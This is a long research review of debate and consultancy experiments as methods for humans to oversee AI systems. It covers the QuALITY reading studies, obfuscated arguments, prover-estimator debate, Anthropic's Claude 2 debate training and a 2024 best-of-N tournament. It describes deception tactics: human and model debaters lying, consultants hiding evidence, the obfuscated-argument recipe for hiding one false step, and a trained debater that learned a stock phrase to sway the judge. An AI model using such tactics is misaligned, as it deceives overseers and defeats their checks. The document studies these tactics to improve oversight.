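In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University tested whether people also benefit from reading each side's arguments about its quotations. Unlike quotations or pixels, these arguments can be false. The debaters were 14 experienced freelance writers, who worked from QuALITY, a reading test that mostly uses science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers reduced each question to the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assigned each writer one of the two. The writer produced an argument of up to 500 characters and selected one to three short quotations. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was correct or 50 cents if it was incorrect, because incorrect answers were harder to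 defend. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

The judges were 194 online workers, three per question. Unlike the judge of the Gorb question, they could open the whole story, but they had only 90 seconds, too little time to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations chosen by both sides, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues had chosen each wrong answer because it had misled hurried readers, because careful readers had thought it the best distractor, or for both reasons, and they report accuracy separately for each group.

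| Wrong answer tempted | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations helped in every group. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points, which Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect.

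They doubt that the time limit explains the result, because pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Mistrust may have played a part. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said that they ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading. But these judges were no more or less accurate than those who used the arguments. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, and 4.2 points more likely for each extra quotation. Length and number of quotations are poor evidence of which answer is correct, so a debater under optimisation pressure could exploit both.

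One explanation for the first study's result was that neither writer had seen the other's case, since the strength of debate might lie in rebuttals that name the flaws in an opponent's argument. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired ten writers to compose a counter-argument to each existing argument. They recruited 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Each judge answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In a comparison condition, judges had the story and quotations but no arguments. Judges could abstain, and the payments made abstaining worthwhile unless they were at least 60% sure of their answer. In a later round, the researchers raised that threshold to 75%.

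| Final judgement | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% threshold, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% threshold, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% threshold, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences in accuracy among judges who answered was statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues suspect that the questions are the reason. Some ask about a story's mood or meaning, where the wrong answer is partly defensible, so the two sides are almost equally convincing. On factual questions, they found that writers with the correct answer relied on the relevant passage, while their opponents used more varied methods, including lies and facts taken out of context. Bad writing does not seem to explain the lack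 of significant differences. Team members rated a sample of the texts from 1 to 10, and the averages were 7.5 for correct arguments, 7.2 for incorrect ones, 7.9 for correct counter-arguments and 7.1 for incorrect ones. About nine in ten of the sampled counter-arguments clearly addressed the opponent rather than simply repeating the opening argument.

That variety matters for optimisation because, in the worked model of best-of-N, selection gives a bigger advantage to the side whose arguments vary more in quality. Here the liars had more options, but the studies can't show whether selection would have helped them, because nobody selected the arguments and the writers' only training was some feedback and bonuses.

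The null results are also narrower than the two titles suggest. Judges in the main comparison had quotations from both sides whether or not they saw arguments, so the studies measure what arguments add to evidence both sides have already chosen. Neither study had a consultancy condition. Judges could also search the story, which left less for the debaters to contribute. Debate did help on the same reading test in 2023, when experimenters hid the story. The second turn may matter less than Parrish and colleagues hoped. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used trained debaters and found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

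### An error that neither debater can locate

In a debate about a 5,000-word story, the honest debater can usually find the line that refutes a lie. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes what happens when the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but can't find the mistake in the argument for it.

The researchers had been running debates between people on physics problems. The judges had passed a test of careful reasoning but had failed at least one easy physics question. At first, dishonest debaters did well by dodging questions, or by making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, they added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the statement was made, so the copy has not seen the rest of the debate. In debates between people,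 a teammate who has read only up to that point plays the copy. The dishonest debaters also used another method, and the researchers found no rule that stopped it.

For example, suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is in fact the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. RSA encryption is secure only because nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If the honest debater guesses, they will probably pick a range that contains no factor. In the earlier prime-counting game, Bob could always name the false half, but only because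 the theory assumed he had unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to fool a judge. The honest debater might explain that factoring is far harder than testing for primality, so failing to find a factor proves little. They worry more about their physics debates, in which dishonest arguments about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string looked much like honest ones.

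Their general recipe works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true as far as anyone can tell, and asserts both A and "if A then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. Exactly one assertion is therefore false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can then use a variant of this trick to split each assertion in two, turning a true assertion into two true ones and a false assertion into one true and one false. After k rounds there are 2^k assertions (1,024 after ten rounds), of which one is false.

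Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side calls reliable and the other says contains an error somewhere. If the judge checks a step, it will be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

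### Why the gap could vanish

Suppose a judge hears equal numbers of correct and obfuscated arguments, each with 1,024 steps, and has time to check ten random steps in each. The judge will find the error in about 1% of the obfuscated arguments. If the judge accepts every argument in which they find no error, they accept all the correct arguments and 99% of the incorrect ones. Correct arguments then win only one percentage point more often than incorrect ones, and the judge's accuracy is 50.5%. Rejecting every long argument gives 50%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check about 820 steps per argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that, with that much effort available, both sides might as well write out their full arguments for a checker to read.

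A competent opponent can point out the mistakes of an unskilled dishonest debater, but training favours arguments whose mistakes the opponent cannot find. The honest debater also improves with training, though extra skill doesn't help if finding the error takes more computation than either side has. The honest debater's advantage could therefore disappear with more training than an experiment covers.

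Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions outside mathematics depend on arguments too long or too fragile to check. An expert may know something through experience, using concepts a layperson lacks, and a step-by-step explanation for a layperson may be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem for AI systems, where a computation that is short for the AI can be too long for it to write out in human-readable form. The evidence that people cannot find the errors is weaker. A commenter asked whether other experts had been shown the physics transcripts to see if they could find the flaw, and the researchers had not done this systematically.

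### Undecided debates

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that judges reward an agent who admits ignorance, provided that it can defend the admission. A debate can then end without a winner on the original question. Suppose the question is who will win a long board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice may say that 100 moves are too few to settle it. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Alice has justified her claim of ignorance unless Bob wins within the 100 moves, which would refute it.

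The honest debater could respond to an obfuscated argument by saying that it proves nothing, because neither side could find an error if there were one. One commenter on *Debate update* proposed a debate about the argument itself on these grounds. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. A physicist may distrust an argument because, after many similar problems, the approach feels messy, and that is hard to prove to a judge. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about a long correct argument.

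An undecided verdict therefore protects the judge from accepting a falsehood, but it may also leave correct answers unrewarded. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice if models admitted ignorance too often, but they might not notice when a model should have admitted ignorance and its opponent could not show this.

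A stricter policy is to demand complete arguments, as the doubly-efficient protocols of 2023 do. This removes the obfuscated arguments problem because it leaves no unexplored step in which to hide an error. But the model then has to write out every step in a form that a person could judge, which rules out the long arguments that the 2018 proposal was meant to handle.

### Prover-estimator debate

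Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short path through a long argument but change who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her case into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and how those probabilities depend on each other, rather than choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge.

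If Alice correctly says whether Bob's probability was too high or too low, she earns points in proportion to his error, and he loses the same number. In the earlier rounds, his error is the difference between his probability for a subclaim and the probability implied by those he gave for its parts. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human judgement.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say the conclusion is certainly false, on the grounds that exactly one of the ten is wrong. To win, Alice has to point to a probability that is badly wrong. She will usually pick a true subclaim, where Bob's 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to at most one point. Bob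 therefore wins when neither side can find the flaw.

An honest Alice can beat a Bob who assigns low probabilities to true subclaims, because she can say his probabilities are too low and follow the disagreement down to a step a person can judge. The points at stake grow with each round, so her eventual gain exceeds her earlier losses. This argument depends on two assumptions.

The first is provability, which means Alice must be able to correctly answer every subclaim her argument might lead to. The second is stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion they support can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however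 many studies there are. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims to be true is much more fragile. If each has a 1/q chance of being false, there may always be one that is false, so ρ = q.

The main theorem has two parts. If both assumptions hold on nearly all questions, an honest Alice earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on those questions against any Bob, where d is the number of rounds after the first. And for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average score to at most

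(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that he can shrink by using more computation. The second part doesn't need stability, so a liar cannot escape it by choosing fragile arguments. Together, the two parts mean that when Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it as well as he can, her best strategy is to answer almost every question correctly. Developers could also look at Alice's average score and see whether training had succeeded.

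Training may still fail to find these strategies. The theorem shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and in the worst case he needs a lot of computation. The bound on his computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The bound also grows with 1/η², and η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1) for the result to be useful. With d = 10, raising ρ from 2 to 4 multiplies that part of the bound by about four million.

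The guarantee also depends on accurate human judgement in the last round, and it covers Bob's average result, so Alice could still win with false answers on some questions. If every correct argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. But the protocol may reject correct arguments like the honest ones in the physics debates. These were also long, with many steps that all had to hold, and judges often needed to be 99% sure of a step to decide correctly. The first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

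A safety argument based on debate still has to assume that obfuscation is under control, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists this among its requirements. Experiments have not yet tested the assumption well. Irving wrote in a forum comment that studies of scalable oversight since the original work had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and he called for new datasets designed to expose them. Questions about a short story are poorly suited to exposing them because a single quotation can settle the answer.

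## Debate and consultancy over a hidden text, 2023

In 2023, researchers at New York University and at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, returned to QuALITY, the reading test on which debate had failed to help in 2022. This time they did not let the judge read the story. The New York group used skilled human debaters and compared debate with consultancy, while Anthropic trained a language model to argue.

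### The hidden-text task

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) designed *QuALITY* so that skimming would not be enough. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write ten questions about it, with four possible answers each. Five people then had 45 seconds per question to search the text and answer. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit, answered the question and picked out the most tempting wrong answer. The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of the hurried readers got wrong. In a later check, the majority answer of three new readers with unlimited time was correct on 93.5% of a sample, and on 89.1% of the hard questions in it.

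Michael and colleagues used only hard questions about science-fiction stories, and only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. They dropped questions that readers thought they could answer from a sentence or two, because a debater could settle those with one quotation. For each remaining question, they kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had most often called tempting. With the story hidden, judges usually started out unsure, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% at the start of 91% of debates.

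Researchers call this kind of experiment sandwiching, because the AI system's ability falls between that of the non-expert judge and that of an expert. As Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, it is hard to measure whether a protocol raises people to a superhuman level, but experimenters can measure whether it raises someone who hasn't read a story to the level of someone who has.

Judges in this task depend on quotations, since everything else a debater writes could be false. In Michael and colleagues' version, a debater can write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 can be quotations, and the judge sees verbatim quotations highlighted in yellow. Together, two debaters can reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. In Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the debater is a language model that puts its quotations between tags. Software labels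 each quotation verified or unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only the verified ones.

The check shows that the quoted words appear in the story, but not what they mean there. It is also strict, so a small copying error gets the same label as an invented passage. In one of Anthropic's debates, the judge had to decide whether a character named Dan had taken his companion to a time machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer was the prison. The case for the factory consisted of genuine quotations, including a phone-book entry for a company called Time, Incorporated. The best evidence for the prison was a passage in which their vehicle passes through a barred door, but the software marked it as unverified, so a judge who followed the instructions strictly would have had to ignore it.

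### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest debaters they could get, as stand-ins for future AI systems. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. They included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

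log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, and one who gives the correct answer only a 1% chance scores below −6.6. A judge who is 90% sure should pay for another round if it will make them 92% sure. Debaters received the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their own answer, with no penalty for length, so a debater who was losing had no reason to hurry the end.

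The group ran the same protocols with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in place of the human debaters. People judged every session.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round (characters) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
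| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would reach about 92.5%, because the debaters found some of the official answers disputable or wrong. If guessing gives 50%, judges closed about 80% of the gap between guessing and a perfect judge in debate, and about 56% in consultancy.

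The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies, and judges saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to supply more evidence because nothing else supports their claims, whereas a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

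Consultancy looks worse by the judges' scores than by their accuracy. Its judges averaged −1.24, below the −1 they would have earned by declaring 50% at the outset. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall. Even without it, they would have scored no better than by declaring 50%, because one confident mistake cancels the gains from several correct answers. Judges in debates were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right, but they were still overconfident at the top of the range. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

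The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers did not assign sessions to the two protocols at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed consultancy only in June, by which time some participants had changed. After they adjusted for which judge heard each session, the p-value was 0.0487. The result is reasonable evidence that an opponent helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

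Michael and colleagues give three reasons why debate helped here when Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit. The 2022 judges could skim the story, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments. They also couldn't question the debaters. And their debates ended after one reply at most, whereas in 2023 a dishonest debater always had to expect another round. The 2023 experiment changed all three conditions at once, so it can't show which mattered. The group saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments, but had not designed its questions to provoke them.

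### What the consultants left out

When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges believed them 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so if consultants argued for each side equally often, judges must have believed about 88% of those who argued for the correct answer.

One question about the story "The Cool War" shows how this happened. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. He tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", which seems to support the wrong answer. But he also pockets an invoice from their room and later leaves it in a stolen car, where it incriminates them.

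In the debate, the judge was at first 70% confident in the wrong answer. The debater with the correct answer then quoted the line in which Pashkov drops the invoice on the car's front seat. The opponent never addressed the quote, and after three rounds the judge was 99% confident in the correct answer.

In the consultancy, a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judge seemed to suspect a trick, and asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other side. The consultant appeared to cooperate, mentioning that the Cubans are arrested with a cache of arms and calling that a hard case to make, but did not mention that Pashkov planted the invoice. The judge asked for a summary, then for the first and last 500 characters of the story. None of these contained that detail. After eleven turns the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that "evidence could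 be being hidden here".

The researchers looked for the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, and a verdict could have several. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Judges overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the mistaken debates, and in 33% they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could answer the point that had swayed them.

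Michael and colleagues infer that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, because an expert honest debater would find the missing evidence. They expect consultancy to get worse, because an expert liar would hide evidence better. But the percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes in each protocol, and they cover only the mistakes that these debaters produced. The researchers point out that more skill would also help the dishonest debater. Past errors don't show how often a better liar would have won.

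Judges learned to question consultants by presenting their own version of the opposing case, which the consultant then had to find evidence against, and by asking for the text surrounding a quotation. Some asked for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned. Consultants learned that they could deny that contrary evidence existed, but that appearing cooperative helped when the judge became suspicious. The judges' tactics depend on guessing where the hidden evidence might be, which is feasible in a story of a few thousand words but would be much harder in a scientific literature.

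Honesty was not always the obvious strategy, even for the debater with the correct answer. Under Irving and colleagues' 2018 rules, a debater caught lying would have lost automatically. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because people make honest mistakes, and asked judges only to decide which answer was officially correct. Judges still tended to turn against anyone caught in an obvious lie. Even so, at least one debater with the correct answer decided that a deliberate lie would help, and in two of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had been caught saying something false.

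### Why GPT-4 showed no benefit

When GPT-4 made the arguments, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for human debaters. In each of the first four rounds of the GPT-4 debate about Pashkov, both sides quoted his remark about disturbances near the United States, while the judge kept asking for other evidence. Judges also rated GPT-4 much lower than human debaters for engaging with the opponent's arguments.

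Debate helps little if the opponent doesn't find the flaws in the other side's case. But GPT-4 was also a poor liar, which made consultancy easier to judge. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. They could sometimes expose a lying consultant by asking it to summarise the whole story, because its summary would give away the correct answer. When the consultant told the truth, judges got no such giveaway and were left with some doubt. Michael and colleagues think the model's training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at lying. They also suspect better instructions might have produced a stronger debater.

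*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* treats the change from GPT-4 to human debaters as an increase in skill. On that reading, judge accuracy rose with skill from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, as supporters of debate would hope. This is weak evidence about optimisation, because neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result, and two kinds of debater are too few to establish a trend. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill, since nobody had trained the people to avoid arguing for falsehoods. A better test would gradually make the same debater more persuasive.

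### Training a debater and a judge at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan tried this with Claude 2, Anthropic's main model in 2023. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents or to stay coherent over several rounds, so he reduced each debate to two opening arguments. Each debater wrote without seeing the other's argument, but could try to rebut likely opposing arguments. The judge, also based on Claude 2, read both arguments and chose an answer.

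This arrangement lets the judge compare two cases, but neither side can respond to what the other has written. It therefore can't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, except when a debater guesses the lie in advance.

The work began with best-of-N selection against a dummy opponent, with the judge itself scoring the candidate arguments. Comparing every candidate with every opposing candidate would have been closer to a real contest, but with N = 16 it would have taken 256 judgements per question instead of 32. Elo ratings rose steadily with N. This was mainly a check that the method worked, because the judge was choosing between arguments it had already selected.

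Radhakrishnan then trained the debater by reinforcement learning. One copy of the model argued for answer A and another for answer B. The judge produced a logit, or raw score, for each answer, and the rewards were

reward for A = logit(A) − logit(B)

reward for B = logit(B) − logit(A).

The two rewards always sum to zero, and if only the two answers are considered, each reward equals the judge's log-odds for that side's answer. The debater therefore gains a lot by making a nearly convinced judge certain. At first the debater also received a reward from a model of human preferences, but Radhakrishnan found that training worked about as well without it.

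In early runs, before the researchers also began training the judge, the debater learned a simple form of judge hacking. When arguing for the wrong answer, it would open by saying that the other answer might seem correct at first glance but that a closer look favoured its own. This phrase made the judge more likely to side with the debater, whether or not the closer look revealed anything. This behaviour appeared even in a short training run.

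To prevent such tricks, the researchers trained the judge in parallel. They taught it to predict the correct answer from the two arguments on some questions, and the stock phrase stopped being a problem. This step needs an answer key, unlike the debater's reward. They also trained a naive judge to see how much a judge could learn without the debate. They used 1,586 questions for training and tested the judges on another 500.

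| Judge accuracy on the 500 test questions | Before training | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads both arguments | 73.1% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Naive judge | 67.2% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

The naive judge learned nothing that carried over to new questions, so the other judge's improvement must have come from getting better at reading arguments. That judge's lead over the naive judge grew from about 6 points to about 11. With 500 questions, chance can easily move one of these figures by two points, so the change over the first 25 steps means little, but the full rise is harder to attribute to chance.

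A naive judge that scores 67% also needed the debate much less than Michael and colleagues' judges, who started near 50%. The training and test questions total 2,086, the same number as in QuALITY's development set, which includes easier questions and magazine articles as well as hard questions about fiction. A language model may also have seen the texts before, since Project Gutenberg's books are freely available online. Michael and colleagues had warned that an AI judge might use its memory of a story instead of the arguments.

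### More persuasive, but no clearer gain for the truth

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection each made the debater more persuasive, as measured by its Elo rating, and their effects were additive. Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, puts the gain at about 100 points, enough to win roughly 64% of debates against the original model. He concludes that the system as a whole became better at finding the truth even though the dishonest debater also became more effective.

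That is a fair description of the system, but it doesn't mean that more persuasive arguments helped the judge. Each accuracy figure in the table averages debates by all the debaters, from the original model to the most heavily optimised. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% therefore measures the effect of training the judge with the correct answers. Measuring the effect of persuasion requires holding the judge fixed and comparing debaters of different strengths. When Radhakrishnan did this by plotting judge accuracy against debater Elo, he saw no strong effect.

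He suspects that the models of the time were not capable enough. The design may also explain the flat result. Without rebuttals, a stronger honest debater could not expose a particular lie, which is how persuasiveness is supposed to help the truth. If the whole range was only about 100 points, a modest slope would also have been hard to see. The flat result is therefore poor evidence that persuasion and truth are unrelated, but it did not support the hope that optimisation would favour the truth.

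Radhakrishnan also matched honest and dishonest debaters of unequal strength. Accuracy fell considerably when the dishonest debater was stronger, although the judge with 50 steps of training resisted this better than the earlier judges. Any judge whom debating skill can influence will show some drop, so the important result is its size. By the Elo formula, 77.7% accuracy with equal debaters corresponds to an advantage of about 217 points for the correct answer. A dishonest debater rated that much higher than the honest one would reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%. The naive judge's 67% accuracy is equivalent to 123 points, so more than half of the advantage may have come from what a judge could guess without hearing either debater.

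Self-play avoids large mismatches because both sides use the same model, but the 217-point gap will still shrink if training improves that model more at defending wrong answers than correct ones.

Radhakrishnan proposed a more convincing test, which would train a debater and a judge on tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and continue training the debater on a new task. If the judge's accuracy on the new task rose, the improvement could only come from the arguments. He thought the main obstacle was the shortage of suitable tasks. Nobody had yet shown, with a fixed judge, that accuracy rises as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues reported this in 2024, from a tournament that used selection instead of training.

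## Best-of-N selection in debate and consultancy, 2024

In February 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that a judge's accuracy rose as selection made debaters more persuasive, but fell as it made consultants more persuasive.

### Twenty debaters and one judge

The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY, filtered much as Michael and colleagues had done, and the judge again could not see the story. Each debate lasted three rounds, with arguments of 70 to 150 words, and consultants could again write twice as much. The prompts gave each debater a private scratchpad and advised it to explain the context in the first round, attack the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's attack in the third. Without this advice, the models tended to repeat themselves, as GPT-4 had done in the New York experiment.

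Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models released in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some used best-of-N, with N up to 32. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic that had read the story wrote up to 16 short critiques of a draft. A scoring model picked the most helpful critique, and the debater then rewrote the draft. In both methods the scoring model, like the judge, could not see the story.

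Best-of-N selection worked better than critiques. GPT-4-Turbo with the best of four arguments beat GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques in 56.6% of debates. The researchers infer that recognising a good argument is easier than writing a critique that improves one. Critiques also made debaters with the wrong answer more likely to concede, because the critic could ask for evidence that the story did not contain.

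The researchers rated 20 debaters in a Swiss tournament, which pairs entrants with similar records. It ran for four rounds and 40 matches, compared with 190 for a full round-robin. Each match covered 291 questions, with a second run in which the debaters swapped answers, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the win rates. To measure judge accuracy, they then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. Because the two sets of questions were separate, a debater could not get both a high rating and a high accuracy just because one set happened to suit it.

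GPT-4-Turbo was both the scoring model and the judge, so selection directly favoured arguments that the judge preferred. To test whether the results depended on this, the researchers had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had played no part in the selection, judge the same transcripts. Selection still helped under these judges, but less. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the same model without selection in 77% of debates when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 73% when Claude 2.1 judged and 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Some of that decline may have occurred because the weaker judges were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, rather than because their preferences differed.

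### Debate

Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and the gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judge accuracy on the separate questions also rose with debaters' overall ratings, under all three judges. With GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16, the judge was right in 75.6% of debates, equivalent to an advantage of about 196 Elo points for the correct answer. A judge with access to the story scored 92.5%.

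Khan and colleagues conclude that optimising for persuasiveness can make models more truthful. But the 20 debaters differ in both underlying model and amount of selection, and the researchers found that the underlying model predicted persuasiveness better. A more capable model might give the judge better evidence for reasons unrelated to selection, such as understanding the story better. A rising line through all 20 debaters therefore mixes the effects of capability and optimisation pressure.

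The published win rates imply that the strongest debater is roughly 400 Elo points above the weakest. Best-of-16 selection accounts for about 80 points with GPT-4-Turbo, 110 with Claude 2.1 and 210 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Judge accuracy still rose with persuasiveness when the comparison included only best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, although this comparison also includes differences between the two models.

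This may explain why Radhakrishnan's plot at Anthropic was flat in 2023. His debaters all came from one model, and training and selection together moved it by about 100 points. Selection moved GPT-4-Turbo by a similar amount in 2024, so a trend within that model alone would also have been hard to see. Rebuttals, which only the 2024 debates had, are unlikely to explain the difference, because model judges did no better after three rounds than after one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later measured the same relation between versions of one trained debater, which separates the effect of optimisation from that of capability.

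The amount of selection was also modest. Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond N = 16. They suspect this is because they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 for N = 32, which may have made the candidates too varied. The individual matches suggest the gains had nearly stopped by N = 8.

| Match | Share of debates won by the first |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53.4% |
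| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-8 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 against best-of-8 | 50.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-32 | 50.5% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 against best-of-8 | 54.6% |

With 582 debates per match, chance can move a win rate by two percentage points, so the three matches between GPT-4-Turbo debaters with N of 8 or more are effectively draws. Best-of-8 and best-of-16 used the same temperature, so temperature can't fully explain the plateau. Claude 2.1 was still improving. For the strongest model, the experiment therefore tests only light optimisation pressure, and the plateau is specific to best-of-N selection. Further training might still make the arguments more persuasive.

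Judge accuracy was lower and less closely related to debater skill when the researchers selected arguments with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences, but GPT-4-Base was also a poor scorer, with a strong bias towards whichever answer came first. The comparison also reused Elo ratings from the original tournament, although a new scoring model may change how persuasive each debater is. The result is still a reason for caution about using best-of-N selection with human supervisors, because developers would have to select arguments with a model that only approximates what people find convincing.

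### Consultancy

Selection helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones, and judge accuracy fell as N rose. With best-of-16, GPT-4-Turbo as judge was right in only 54% of consultancies. By the consultancy formula, it chose the consultant's answer eight percentage points more often when that answer was correct than when it was incorrect.

The gap in win rate can shrink while the gap in log-odds grows. The paper plots the consultants' win rates at each N but does not list the values, so the published results do not show whether the gap in log-odds grew or shrank.

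In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the original code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-N selection. This small replication, which cost about $60, gives an approximate baseline.

| Protocol, no selection | Judge correct, out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | 16 | 40% |
| Correct consultant | 39 | 97.5% |
| Incorrect consultant | 13 | 32.5% |
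| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Interactive debate | 30 | 75% |
| Judge who reads the story | 34 | 85% |

Fleming reports an average consultancy accuracy of 57.5%, but the two consultancy rows average 65%. The judge believed correct consultants 97.5% of the time and incorrect ones 67.5% of the time, a gap of 30 percentage points in win rate and about 2.9 in log-odds.

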